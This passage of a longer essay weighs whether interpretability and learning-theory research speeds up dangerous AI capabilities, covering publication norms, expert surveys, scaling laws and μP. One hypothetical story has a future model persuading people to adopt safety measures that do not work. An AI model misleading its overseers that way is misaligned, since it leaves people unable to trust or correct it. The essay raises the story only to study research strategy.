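In 2023, he guessed that the field was "not close" to such insights. He thought it needed to grow and that secrecy would hinder that. But if interpretability ever became good enough to make a real difference to humanity's prospects, he expected it to produce serious capabilities gains before it produced safety. He therefore thought researchers would have to make their work private before those gains began.

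The order in which results arrive matters even when the research helps safety more than capabilities overall. Suppose dangerous capabilities are 54 months away, and a research programme will complete the necessary safety work in month 48. In month 24, the programme produces a technique that makes training cheaper and brings the dangerous capabilities 8 months closer. They now arrive in month 46, two months before the safety work is ready. These numbers are invented, but they show how a programme could fail because its capabilities results came first.

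Soares gave little argument for expecting this order. One possible argument is that a partial understanding of a network may be enough to suggest a few improvements, which developers can then test, whereas ruling out hidden misbehaviour may take a nearly complete understanding. But partial understanding can also expose particular faults, which people can fix before they understand the rest.

Some researchers are looking for what Soares feared. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* urges the field to make interpretability more useful by seeking methods that lead clearly from analysis to improvement.

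As a remedy, Soares proposed the closed network that he later recommended to capabilities researchers too. He admitted that secrecy has costs, and said it was much more important to make direct capabilities research private. He also accepted that open publication could in principle improve humanity's chances even if it brought dangerous AI nearer, though he suspected that in reality it didn't.

Several people who commented on the post thought he had underestimated the downsides of secrecy. One of them, 1a3orn, argued that interpretability consists partly of tools, which improve because thousands of people use them, complain about them and make small changes, whereas people who favour secrecy imagine it as a theory that a single great insight will complete. Cars improved this way, and so did the free software libraries that most researchers use to build networks. 1a3orn would rather have capabilities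 arrive six months sooner in a world where everyone can easily look inside their models than six months later in a world without such tools. In terms of the safety margin, this is a bet that the tools would save more than six months of safety work.

The argument against secrecy is strong for tools and weaker for theory. Other mathematicians need to check a theorem about why networks generalise, but finding its errors doesn't require thousands of users. So the research that would suffer least from secrecy may also be the most dangerous to release, which fits Soares's proposal quite well.

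Another commenter argued that holding back findings creates a selection problem, because the researchers who do it will be those who worry about alignment. If they slow down and others don't, the fastest systems will increasingly come from teams that share everything and assume that a more capable system will automatically be aligned.

### Publishing and withholding

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) is the fullest treatment of the dilemma, and it begins with the case for publishing. Alignment is probably hard, so many people need to build on each other's work, and newcomers can't do that if documents circulate only among friends. Publication also brings criticism, gives researchers a reason to check their results, and attracts academics to the field.

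They then describe three ways a finding could improve capabilities. An attempt to make a network more interpretable might directly make it better, though they knew of no case where this had happened. A finding might inspire someone else's design, which had already happened at least twice. Or engineers might use an interpretability tool for debugging. They concede that detailed understanding of networks had contributed very little to capabilities up to then, but this doesn't reassure them. They think a finding's usefulness for capabilities is probably proportional to its usefulness for safety, so the lack of side effects may only mean that the field wasn't yet good enough to have any effects.

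Track records are also a poor guide because most papers change nothing and a few change the whole field. Someone who has published five minor results without doing harm has therefore learned little about what will happen with a major one. Hobbhahn and Chan's example is superposition, the way a network appears to store more concepts than it has neurons by letting them overlap. A breakthrough in understanding superposition might make a model's computations much easier to read. It might also suggest a design that needs a tenth of the compute, the single tenfold jump from the threshold example.

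They think there's no general answer, so they recommend what they call differential publishing, with caution as the default because "it's hard to unpublish". Researchers would at first show a foundational insight only to a few trusted people, because it could change how everyone designs or trains networks. They could publish another example of a known mechanism widely. Methods that only detect whether a model represents some concept are also relatively safe to publish. Venues such as LessWrong fall between private sharing and wide publication, because a larger share of their readers care about alignment than at an academic conference, although a popular post can spread beyond those readers.

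By this standard, the theory of deep learning that Simon and colleagues hope for belongs near the dangerous end, because it is meant to be foundational. Sharing it only privately would also be odd, since they want it partly to help regulators describe what they regulate.

Hobbhahn and Chan asked several researchers for their views, which differed widely. Richard Ngo thought that publishing almost all such work was straightforwardly good and that there were much bigger things to worry about. Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability, cared more about what people choose to study. If a result would be harmful to publish, he wrote, the researcher should probably have worked on something else. He opposed secrecy and thought trying to track indirect effects on capabilities would paralyse people. Stephen Casper pointed out that techniques for making networks more interpretable often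 make them perform worse, and that worries about basic insights apply to the science of machine learning in general.

A contributor named only as Lucius took nearly the opposite view. He thought alignment might require understanding language models well enough to write one about as good as GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, by hand and without any training. He saw little sign that today's designs, found largely by guesswork, were close to the best the hardware allowed, so anyone who understood that much could probably also build something far more powerful. One commenter on the post compared neural-network theory to quantum mechanics, which doesn't divide neatly into a part for reactors and a part for bombs. On this view, nobody can pick out the safe insights in advance, and people may recognise them only years after publication. That would defeat differential publishing, which depends on researchers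 judging their own results before anyone else has used them.

In the reply most relevant to learning theory, a commenter doubted that any of this research had much effect on capabilities. The commenter argued that many people are trying very hard to get more out of gradient descent, the usual training method, and find it difficult, so someone who proves theorems about learning for other reasons is unlikely to succeed by accident. The commenter also noted that far fewer people work on interpretability than on capabilities, so publishing seems to help interpretability gain on capabilities. An opponent pointed to the physicists who studied nuclear fission without trying to make a weapon.

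The worry that theory will accidentally speed up training is about rare results. A typical theorem is unlikely to do so, and the fission example doesn't change that. But if one project in a thousand yields a tenfold gain in efficiency, the average effect of theory may be large even though the other 999 projects look harmless.

One commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* (2023), a post about a network design inspired by interpretability work, argued that even a neutral insight will mostly serve capabilities, because far more people work on capabilities than on alignment and their problem is easier. Another replied that if a problem is easy because there are many ways to solve it, one more way adds little, whereas a single workable approach to a problem that nobody can solve would be enormously valuable. The reply is sound, but it applies only to insights that open up such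 an approach.

A middle position is to choose safer topics instead of keeping findings secret. Mckernon and Shovelain (2023), in *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, think it is safer to study an AI's values than its plans, because knowing how it plans could help somebody improve its planning. They also prefer methods that explain an AI to people over methods that could explain it to itself, which it might use to improve itself. They agree with Soares about limited sharing, and compare it to keeping smallpox samples in secure laboratories. But their example of an insight that raised capabilities is DeepMind's study of how to divide compute between model size and data. That was scaling research by a company that scales up models, and safety researchers would not have stopped it by adopting a norm of limited sharing or choosing different topics.

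### A survey about acceleration

One funder tried to find out whether people who work on AI risk would accept some acceleration of AI progress in exchange for knowledge. In November 2023, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker since renamed Coefficient Giving, announced *Two New Requests for Proposals* for research into the real-world capabilities and effects of language models. She thought this work would probably bring very powerful AI sooner, for example by revealing commercial uses or helping researchers improve their designs faster. She also thought it would help convince people that such AI was close, if it was, and allow precautions that take effect when models reach particular capabilities.

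Before going ahead with her plans, Cotra surveyed others and published the results in *Survey on the acceleration risks of our new RFPs* (2023). She was worried about the unilateralist's curse. When any one of many people can take a step alone, the most optimistic of them is likely to take it even if most of the others think it harmful. She sent her plans, with a page on risks and benefits, to 47 relatively senior people who had worked full-time on AI risk for several years. She tried to include academics, company staff, policy researchers and people from Soares's institute. Thirty (64%) replied.

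Asked whether the programme would be positive or negative, leaving aside what else the money could do, they answered as follows.

| Overall view | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Positive | 11 |
| Lean positive | 14 |
| No idea | 4 |
| Lean negative | 1 |
| Negative | 0 |

Of the 30 people who replied, 25 were at least leaning in favour. Even if all 17 who didn't reply had been against it, supporters would still have been a small majority of the 47. The respondents' first reactions were less settled, as 16 liked the idea immediately and 11 felt torn. Twenty-five of the 30 rated the independence of their views at 4 or 5 on a five-point scale.

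Cotra chose the sample, and the respondents knew that the funder asking them favoured the programme, which may have made their replies more favourable. More importantly, she asked about measuring capabilities. Testing whether a language model can book a flight shows developers where the model is weak, but it doesn't give them a method that makes all their chips ten times as useful. The survey therefore shows that concerned experts will tolerate some acceleration to gain knowledge, but it gives little evidence of how much they would tolerate for a theory of training.

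Two of the published answers come closer to that question. Soares had "no idea" whether the programme would do good. He feared that tests would give people false confidence, and saw no workable plan for responding when tests revealed dangerous capabilities. Oliver Habryka leaned in favour, but would have objected to a $5 million run that trained frontier models on a large variety of game environments. He was less sure about generic interpretability research than about Cotra's programme. He guessed that such research did more good than harm, but felt "very uncertain".

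### Scaling also pays for insights

The companies that scale up machine learning are also among the main producers of insights. Pilz and colleagues observe that large investors in compute often employ many talented researchers, who may develop better algorithms that the company keeps to itself. A more efficient method is worth more to a company with a hundred thousand chips than to one with a hundred. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that developers can use a better training algorithm immediately in their next training run.

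Larger models may also push researchers towards theory. One commenter on Soares's post had thought that most advances apart from scale came from trying design changes to see what worked. Others pointed out to him that this gets more expensive as models grow. A team can afford to try twenty variants of a $10,000 run, but if each run costs $100 million, it has a strong reason to work out beforehand which variant will succeed.

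Scaled-up models may eventually do the research themselves. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it can substantially automate AI research, because such a model could drive rapid algorithmic progress without another large training run. A company that only scales up models would then also produce new insights, probably faster than any group of theorists.

Anyone who counts all the later uses of a theory's insights as harms of the theory must also count the insights that scaling funds, and this can reverse the comparison. In the invented example, the scaling run reduced the safety margin by 1.5 months and the theory of training reduced it by two months, so the theory was worse. But if the scaling run also funds or prompts discoveries that bring danger more than half a month nearer, the scaling run is worse.

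Academic theorists usually publish, so their methods reach small developers as well as large ones. Companies often keep theirs secret, which widens their lead but leaves fewer developers for a government to watch. Pilz and colleagues think that oversight of the largest investors can address the most severe risks, at least for a time. People who mainly fear that terrorists or careless amateurs will train dangerous models have reason to prefer that insights stay inside a few companies. That reason is much weaker for people who mainly fear that a leading company will lose control of its own system, because the company has the insight whether or not it is published, and secrecy keeps it from outsiders who might have spotted the danger.

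## The view that theory versus scale is the wrong line to draw

People who argue for or against theory assume that theoretical projects are similar enough to have a typical effect on safety. Some people doubt this and would rather ask which obstacle a project removes or what kind of AI it leads to. A few think individual researchers shouldn't rely on such labels at all.

Some of these views come from answers to a related question. The careers charity 80,000 Hours asked 22 people, whom it considered well informed and knew to disagree, whether someone who wants to reduce the risks of AI should take a job that advances capabilities. Eleven replied, and the charity's *Anonymous advice* (2023) gives their answers in full, identifying each respondent by number instead of name.

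### Which bottleneck a project attacks

Expert 6 thinks capabilities work probably does harm on average by bringing artificial general intelligence closer, but finds this too crude to help much in judging a particular project. Expert 6 would ask whether the project removes a plausible bottleneck to general AI. Most projects that do this make it cheaper to train large models that have some understanding of the world, for example through better architectures, optimisers or hardware. Expert 6 thinks publishing this work is probably harmful, "but not obviously so". Machine-learning theory projects deserve less scrutiny because they are only loosely connected to general AI, and so do projects that apply machine learning to practical problems.

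This test favors scaling more than one might expect. If developers spend $10 million on their largest training runs when investors would pay for runs of $10 billion, spending could quickly rise a thousandfold once somebody shows that general AI is close, and capabilities would jump with it. If developers are already spending $5 billion, spending can only double. Expert 6 therefore thinks that spending more now could give the world longer to live with and study nearly general models. The argument weakens as spending approaches the limit. Expert 6 also concedes that larger runs usually involve some bottleneck work, and that much alignment research doesn't need the most capable models.

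Under this test, a theory of optimisers deserves less scrutiny because it is machine-learning theory, but more because it may lead to better optimisers, which are one of Expert 6's own examples of bottleneck work. Expert 6 is probably lenient towards theory because most of it has nothing to do with training large models efficiently, so a theory that does should not get the same leniency. But a theorist may not know whether a theory will bear on efficient training until it is finished.

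More fundamentally, researchers disagree about the main barrier between today's AI and dangerous superintelligence. *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, an online post, proposes that safety researchers help to reduce "slop", meaning AI output that looks convincing but is wrong. Its author fears that a developer will ask an AI system how to control its more powerful successors, receive a plausible answer that doesn't work, and act on it. A commenter who defended the proposal had in mind work that would bring helpful capabilities three days closer for every day it brought dangerous ones closer. A critic put the ratio at one to one. In the critic's view, the main barrier is AI's inability to form correct and coherent understandings of complex subjects, and a system that produced much less slop would have overcome it.

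The same critic thought that the world already has far more computing power than superintelligence needs. Someone who believes this has little reason to worry about an optimiser that reduces the compute needed for training, but should worry about a theory of how to generalise correctly to new subjects. Someone who thinks compute is the bottleneck should worry more about the optimiser. So two people could apply Expert 6's test faithfully and reach opposite conclusions about the same paper.

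Expert 6 also gives credit to capabilities work that makes new alignment research possible. Expert 3 responds with a hypothetical problem that takes 20 years to solve without a general AI to study and ten years with one, in a world that survives for only five years after such AI arrives. If work proceeds at a steady rate, those five years are enough to solve half the problem, and the other half takes ten years of work beforehand. If a capabilities project brings general AI forward by a year, the world loses a year of that earlier work, which is a twentieth of the solution. Expert 3 thinks a few advances may be worth that loss, provided they come from the alignment work that most needs an early start and stay private. But "few can tell where the serial bottlenecks are", so Expert 3's rule of thumb is not to advance capabilities.

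### A distinction too blurred to guide individuals

Expert 8 thinks the distinction between capabilities and safety makes sense in the abstract and that large laboratories and funders should pay attention to it, but that individuals often shouldn't, because it is very hard to draw in practice. Research on robustness, or on how models handle data unlike their training data, plausibly advances both. Even a pure gain in safety can be dangerous if it hides signs of a later problem or leads a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back. The boundary has also moved over time. Many people now regard mechanistic interpretability as a valuable long-term bet for safety, but several years earlier it was on the edge of the field. Expert 8 expects some of today's capabilities topics to become accepted as safety research in the same way.

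Research on data efficiency, meaning how much a system learns from each example, could help with both safety and capabilities. In an online discussion of career advice for safety researchers, one participant said that such work looks like capabilities research and that no safety agenda seemed to include it. But teaching an AI system what people value may take many human judgements. If it takes ten million, a company in a hurry will be tempted to use only one million. A method that learns as much from a tenth of the examples would make one million enough, but it would also let the company train a more capable model on the text it already has. The participant saw arguments on both sides and wasn't sure whether safety researchers should work on data efficiency.

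The discussion then turned to a possible link between ordinary errors and adversarial vulnerability, a model's tendency to fail on inputs that someone has altered slightly to fool it. If the two are the same problem, reducing ordinary errors also makes models harder to attack. The participant noted that, on an extreme version of this view, all advances in software are good and all advances in hardware are bad. This is nearly the opposite of the fear that one efficient idea will do more damage than a large supply of chips.

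Expert 8 also argues that one more researcher speeds up the field very little. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS in 2021, so one more would have increased their number by 1/6,000. If the field's progress were proportional to the number of authors, a year of one researcher's work would bring future capabilities about an hour and a half closer. Expert 8 thinks one concerned person can easily do enough good to outweigh that by learning from neighbouring fields and influencing colleagues.

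Averages of this kind are of little use in judging theory, where the worry is about rare breakthroughs. Expert 11 also thinks that capabilities work at a large laboratory can be worthwhile, but makes an exception for a stroke of genius that would bring general AI six months closer. By the same arithmetic, that insight would speed up AI as much as 3,000 years of work by the average author. Expert 9 likewise stresses that a few top researchers account for a large share of progress.

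Expert 9 has a better reply to the claim that the distinction is blurred. Much promising alignment work also advances capabilities, but Expert 9 thinks capabilities work rarely advances alignment, and then only by accident. If so, knowing that a project is capabilities work is still good evidence that it will do little for alignment, even though we can't infer much about a project's effect on capabilities from knowing that it is alignment work. Expert 5 warns against "paper-thin excuses" about relevance to alignment, which researchers will easily accept if they stop using the distinction.

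The blurred line between theory and scale also gives some people a reason for more caution. Nielsen (2025) argues that much alignment work speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities and leaves the world just as vulnerable to dangerous technologies. He thinks the fundamental danger is the power that superintelligence will confer, whether or not it stays under human control. Research that makes a model more obedient does little to reduce that danger if its user wants a weapon.

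### The claim that theory does nothing

If theory has hardly any effect, it doesn't matter much whether its effects would be good or bad. In 2022, a group of safety researchers who wanted their field to learn from mainstream machine learning came close to making this argument. They observed that researchers advance machine learning by setting a clear measure of success and trying things until the measure improves, and that mathematical proof has contributed little.

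Their main example was computer vision. In the 1980s, researchers treated it as applied mathematics and worked on geometry, probability and optimisation. Many very able people spent years on this without solving the problem, and by the 2010s networks trained on large collections of images had taken over. The group thought deep learning was even less suited to theory. New papers claim every year to explain why networks generalise, but the question remains open. Engineers often can't say why a method works even after seeing it work, as with the residual connection, which lets a layer's input skip past the layer. One member of the group concluded that because theory had produced so little of use in deep learning, it probably wouldn't produce much for safety either.

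A critic objected that success at raising scores is irrelevant to safety unless somebody can turn safety into a score. The critic still wanted people to find out why residual connections work, so that they can spot risks that no benchmark measures. The critic also read the history differently, arguing that theory shaped learning systems for decades and that developers dropped it because automated learning from data gave better results. On this reading, theory can shape such systems, though they may perform worse, and someone who cares about safety might accept that.

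Finally, the critic argued that purely theoretical arguments had identified failures that later occurred in real systems, and that researchers regularly worked out attacks on image classifiers in theory before anyone tried them. The critic named no particular case, and predicting that a classifier will have a weakness is much easier than predicting everything a language model might do. Still, a single correct warning about a failure that tests would have missed could justify many theorems that led nowhere. The defender conceded that a usable theory would be far more reliable than trial and error, if anyone could produce one. The critic replied that plenty of people already work by trial and error and that safety would benefit if some of their experience went into theory, but did not claim that trial and error could never make AI safe.

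The critic's reply counters the charge that theory is useless, but its examples also suggest that theory is not entirely harmless. They include choices of architecture and more efficient ways to calculate gradients, both of which can improve capabilities. The practical gains that Simon and colleagues credit to theory suggest the same.

Suppose the claim is right anyway, and a year of theory neither reduces the safety work still needed nor brings danger nearer. Theory then has no effect on the safety margin, while the hypothetical scaling run shortens it by 1.5 months. A concerned person would have no reason to fund theory for its results, but might be glad to see people leave scaling to work on it, much as Soares hoped capabilities researchers would find a different hobby.

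### Which kind of AI gets built

Several kinds of AI might reach dangerous capabilities, and some may be easier to control than others. The simple model leaves this out because it has dangerous capabilities arriving on a single date. *When capabilities work is the safe bet* argues that a person who thinks language models are unusually easy to align can rationally work on making them more capable. People think this about language models for several reasons, including that a language model can understand instructions in ordinary words and that a system that completes a long task by writing out each step leaves a record people can read.

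Let q be the probability that the first superintelligence is a language model, d₁ the probability of catastrophe if it is, and d₂ the probability of catastrophe if it isn't. The overall probability of catastrophe is

D = q d₁ + (1 − q) d₂

The post imagines a genius who can change any one of these quantities by 10% of its value. With the invented values q = 50%, d₁ = 10% and d₂ = 50%, the genius has these choices.

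| Work | Effect | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 30% |
| Make language models safer | d₁ falls to 9% | 29.5% |
| Make language models more capable | q rises to 55% | 28% |
| Make the alternatives safer | d₂ falls to 45% | 27.5% |

Making language models more capable reduces D by 0.1 × q × (d₂ − d₁), and making them safer reduces it by 0.1 × q × d₁. So the capabilities work reduces D more when the alternatives are more than twice as dangerous as language models. In this example, though, making the alternatives safer reduces D even more, and it doesn't speed anything up.

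The post includes serious caveats. Its assumption that every quantity is equally easy to change is arbitrary. Progress on language models may be especially hard to speed up because so many people are already working on it, and making the alternatives safe may be so hard that any effort on it is wasted.

The calculation also leaves out time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that when developers hurry, AI spends less time at each level of capability, so safety researchers make less progress at each one, and that competition also draws people away from safety work. Faster progress on language models would therefore increase d₁. In the example, an increase in d₁ from 10% to about 14% would cancel the whole benefit of raising q to 55%. Better language models might make up for the lost time by doing some of the safety research, but *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) warns that safety may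 be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure.

A theory of learning might show people how to build something quite unlike a language model, a possibility that benchmark scores and training costs don't capture. By the reasoning in the table, a theory that lowered q from 50% to 40% would raise the probability of catastrophe from 30% to 34%, even if it made no language model cheaper to train. Someone who thinks that language models are more dangerous, and that a system designed from principles would be easier to control, should welcome the same theory.

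*Anti-Slop Interventions?* describes a case of this disagreement involving logical induction, a mathematical account of how a reasoner can assign sensible probabilities to statements it hasn't yet proved. Logical induction comes with formal guarantees about the reasoning, which current AI systems lack. The post suggests that developers could plausibly use ideas from it to build AI that reasons more coherently, and that safety researchers should perhaps help them. It also reports that several people the author knows have long considered this a risk because it would speed up capabilities.

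He illustrates his side with a deliberately extreme story. Safety researchers invent a way to make a language model apply whatever it knows wherever it is relevant. If they keep the method secret, within two years a more powerful model persuades everyone to adopt safety measures that don't work, and humanity dies. If they publish it, AI advances faster, but the same model assesses its own safety proposals honestly. One commenter replied that such a method was too central to AI capability to release, and preferred to hope for more time.

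### Four verdicts on one theory

In *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning*, Litman and Guo (2026) try to explain why networks large enough to memorise random labels usually do well on new data when the labels are real. They start from the tangent kernel, a table that records, for each pair of training examples, how much a training step on one changes the network's output on the other. They use how this table changes during training to separate the errors that training can reduce from those it can't.

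Suppose a network can't tell two nearly identical photographs apart, and one is labelled "cat" and the other "dog". Training can only raise or lower both "cat" scores together. The disagreement between the labels remains as an error on the training data, but it never enters the parameters, so it can't affect the network's answer on any new photograph. Litman and Guo prove that this holds generally. They call the place where such errors collect the "reservoir".

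Some noise does get into the parameters, because training uses small random batches of examples. A real pattern pushes the parameters the same way in batch after batch, while random differences between batches push them in different directions. With a hundred times as many steps, the pattern's effect grows about a hundredfold, but the effect of the random differences grows only about tenfold.

Older theories of this kind assumed that the kernel stays nearly fixed. In one experiment by Litman and Guo, the kernel changed by up to 4.8 times its original size, and their formula still predicted changes on test data from changes on training data with a correlation of 0.991. But their proof that this relation is exact assumes squared error, and language models normally train on a different loss.

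The theory also yields a training rule. For each parameter, let μ be the average gradient over the b examples in a batch and σ² the variance between examples. The rule changes the parameter only if

μ² > σ² ÷ (b − 1)

If b = 5, σ² = 0.36 and μ = 0.2, then 0.04 is less than 0.09 and the parameter stays where it is, because the examples disagree too much. If μ = 0.5, then 0.25 is greater than 0.09 and it moves. Litman and Guo describe this as a one-line change to Adam, a widely used optimiser. They report that it speeds up grokking by a factor of five. Grokking is when a network suddenly starts to generalise long after it has memorised its training data. They also report that when they tune a model on unreliable human preferences, the change improves results and keeps the model three times closer to its original behaviour.

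| Basis of the verdict | The theory | The training rule |
|---|---|---|
| Bottleneck attacked | Needs little scrutiny | Needs caution if it makes large models cheaper to train |
| Blurred labels | Go ahead if there are good reasons | Go ahead if there are good reasons |
| Theory's past record | Probably no effect | Probably of little use in practice |
| Kind of AI that results | Good or bad depending on which kind gains most | Good or bad depending on which kind gains most |

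Expert 6's test separates the paper's theory from its rule, but publishing only the theory would probably reveal the rule too, since a competent reader could derive it. And if the critic of the anti-slop proposal is right that the bottleneck is correct understanding of new subjects, the theory may need more scrutiny than the rule. Expert 8 would point to the result on human preferences, where one change to the optimiser makes a model both better at its task and less prone to drift. It is hard to foresee which kind of AI would result, because Litman and Guo offer their method for any architecture. The method could help language models and their rivals equally, in which case it would not change q and would only make the winner arrive sooner.

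An experiment could settle part of the disagreement. A laboratory could train two large language models on the same text, one with Adam and one with the modified rule, and compare the compute each needs to reach the same loss. If the modified rule saved a third of the compute, that would be a counterexample to the view that theory does nothing, and Expert 6 would have reason to regret that the paper was public. If it saved none, Expert 6 could stop worrying about the paper. Neither result would change Expert 8's advice to individual researchers, and someone who cares mainly about which kind of AI comes first would still want to know whether the rule helps other kinds of AI more than it helps large language models.

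## How much theory has cut the cost of training

Three methods that large developers use or have tried give some evidence on whether theory makes training much cheaper, as some people fear, or makes no difference, as others believe. Developers use scaling laws to decide how large a model to train with a given amount of compute. The maximal update parameterisation, or μP, lets them tune a small model and reuse its settings on a large one. Muon is an optimiser that some of them now use in place of Adam. All three can save compute, but none of the measured savings comes near the tenfold saving that would most worry a regulator. Theory deserves much more credit for μP than for scaling laws.

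### Dividing a budget between size and data

A developer with a fixed amount of compute can train a large model on a little text or a smaller model on a lot. Language models take in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training costs about six operations per parameter per token:

C ≈ 6ND

where C is compute, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. A developer who doubles N must therefore halve D.

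In 2020, Kaplan and co-authors reported that a language model's loss falls with its size along a power law. They recommended spending most of any extra compute on size, so that a developer with ten times the compute would train a model 5.5 times as large on only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, tested this advice by training over 400 models with between 70 million and 16 billion parameters. They fitted the final losses with the formula

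L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss of an ideal predictor, which is above zero because nobody can be certain of the next word in a text. The second term is the added loss from having a finite model, and the third is the added loss from training it on finite data. A, B, E, α and β are fitted constants.

The best split follows from the two equations. Since D = C/(6N), the loss for a fixed budget depends only on N:

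L = E + A/N^α + B(6N/C)^β

At the lowest point of this curve the derivative with respect to N is zero. Multiplying the derivative by N and rearranging gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

The left side measures how much the loss would fall if the model were slightly larger, and the right side how much it would fall with the same percentage increase in data. Both increases cost the same. If the left side were bigger, the developer could do better by moving compute from data to size. Solving for N and D gives

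N = G(C/6)^a and D = (1/G)(C/6)^b

with a = β/(α + β), b = α/(α + β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α + β)). If α and β are equal, a and b are both one half, and a developer with a hundred times the compute should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text.

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the exponent a in three ways. They found the lowest loss that any of their training runs reached at each level of compute, which gave 0.50. They also trained models of many sizes with each of nine fixed amounts of compute and found the best size for each amount, which gave 0.49. Fitting the formula gave 0.46. Kaplan's estimate was 0.73. With a thousand times the compute, the best model under Kaplan's exponents is about 155 times as large and trains on 6.5 times as much text, while an exponent of 0.5 implies about 32 times as much of each.

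Hoffmann and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to the learning rate, which developers usually lower gradually during training. Kaplan's team used the same schedule for every model and measured some losses partway through. A model trained on 20 billion tokens under a schedule designed for 130 billion still has a high learning rate, so its loss is worse than if the schedule had been designed to end there. This made short runs look worse than they were. Small budgets, which allow only short runs, therefore seemed to need more data than they did, and the need for data seemed to grow more slowly with budget than it does. Kaplan's models were also smaller, many with fewer than 100 million parameters.

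Hoffmann and colleagues tested their advice by training a model, Chinchilla, with the same compute that DeepMind had used for an earlier model, Gopher.

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Exam questions in 57 subjects (MMLU) | 60.0% | 67.6% |
| 62 varied language tasks (BIG-bench) | 54.4% | 65.1% |
| Average toxicity of unprompted text (0 to 1) | 0.081 | 0.087 |

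Chinchilla did better than Gopher on 51 of the 57 exam subjects and worse on four. It also cost less to run, because it was a quarter of the size. It scored much higher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, with 43.6% against 29.5%. Its toxicity scores did not improve, and Hoffmann and colleagues concluded that toxicity in text generated without a prompt is largely independent of how well a model predicts. So a pure efficiency gain improved one behaviour that matters for safety and left another about the same. Hoffmann and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison rests on only two large runs.

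The formula can be used to convert a model's improvement at fixed compute into an estimated saving, but its exponents first need a small correction. The original paper rounds them to α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024) uses 0.336 and 0.283 because they fit the published results better. This changes *a* only from 0.452 to 0.457, which matters less than the gap between the three methods. For the fitted formula, Hoffmann and colleagues report a range for *a* of 0.454 to 0.455. That range excludes the 0.50 from their first method, so the real uncertainty must be larger.

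The formula put the best model for Gopher's budget at 40 billion parameters, which the budget would have allowed to read about 2.4 trillion tokens. Gopher was seven times as large, so its size penalty was 7^(−0.336) = 0.52 times that of the best model. It had an eighth of the data, so its data penalty was 8^0.283 = 1.80 times as high. At the best split the data penalty is α/β = 1.19 times the size penalty. Gopher's loss above E was therefore

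(0.52 + 1.19 × 1.80) ÷ (1 + 1.19) ≈ 1.22

times what it could have been. Along the line of best splits, the loss above E falls in proportion to C^(−0.154), so the best split would have matched Gopher with about 3.6 times less compute. The first method put the best size at 67 billion parameters, and the same calculation then gives a factor of only 2.2.

Either figure would be a large saving from one paper, but part of it came from correcting an earlier mistake. Hoffmann and colleagues observe that, after Kaplan's paper and GPT-3, developers trained many large models on about 300 billion tokens each and used extra compute mainly to make models larger. They wasted compute by relying on a regularity that people had measured but could not explain, until a more careful measurement corrected it.

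Scaling laws came first from experiment, and theory played a small part. Hoffmann and colleagues took the form of their equation from a standard way of breaking down error in statistics, but they got every constant from measurement. Simon and colleagues report that nobody yet knows why loss follows power laws, and that no theory can reliably predict the exponents from the data and the architecture in realistic settings. Work on scaling laws still counts as research that seeks understanding, because it produces predictions.

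Chinchilla's ratio of about 20 tokens per parameter is now mostly a reference point. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is best only for getting the lowest training loss from a fixed training budget. Companies also pay each time somebody uses a model, and a smaller model costs less to run. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* compares two models that reach the same loss, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 276 billion tokens and one with 5.4 billion parameters trained on 367 billion tokens. If users then put 200 billion tokens through either model, the smaller one takes 2.6% less compute for training and use combined, and its advantage grows with use.

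Developers have gone much further than this. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) reports ratios in use from one to more than 50 times Chinchilla's. Meta trained its Llama 3.2 model of about 3 billion parameters on 9 trillion tokens, or roughly 3,200 per parameter. Companies that do this accept a higher training bill in exchange for a cheaper product.

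### Carrying settings from small models to large ones

A good split between model size and data doesn't help much if the learning rate is wrong. Wen, Hall and colleagues changed only the learning rate in a training recipe based on GPT-3 that many researchers use for comparisons, and this made training up to twice as fast for a model with 100 million parameters. Trying different rates is practical on a small model but too expensive on the largest ones. Under the usual set-up, the best rate also changes as the model gets wider, so researchers can't simply tune a small model and copy its rate to a large one.

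A simplified example shows why. A neuron in a layer of width d takes d inputs, multiplies each by a weight and adds up the results:

h = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

The weights start out random, so many of the terms cancel. Training then moves each weight in the direction that reduces the loss, so the changes to the terms mostly have the same sign and add up. Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate η, whatever the width. If the inputs have a size of about 1, one step changes h by about ηd.

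Suppose the best learning rate for a layer of width 256 is 0.004, which changes h by about 1 per step. At a width of 8,192, the same learning rate would change h by about 33 and probably wreck training. A developer who guessed too low would waste compute on steps that were too small.

μP fixes this by scaling the settings with width. As *Learning Rate Transfer for Hybrid Transformer-SSM Architectures* (2026) describes it, the method divides the learning rate of hidden layers by d and sets the variance of their initial weights to 1/d. In the example, the wide layer's learning rate becomes 0.004 × 256 ÷ 8,192 = 0.000125, and a step again changes h by about 1. The developer can now search for the best base rate on the narrow model and apply it to the wide one.

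The theory behind μP came before the method. Mathematicians had been studying what happens to a network as its layers become infinitely wide. In the limit they analysed first, each weight hardly moves during training, and the network's internal representation of its inputs stays nearly fixed. The mathematics is convenient, but real networks learn new representations, so Simon and colleagues think this is the wrong limit to study. Several groups found that scaling the output layer by 1/d instead of 1/√d, where d is the network's width, forces the rest of the network to change. *Learning Rate Transfer in Normalized Transformers* (2026) reports that Yang and Hu then classified the possible limits and identified the one in which the weights move as much as they can without the network becoming unstable. μP consists of the settings that lead to this limit.

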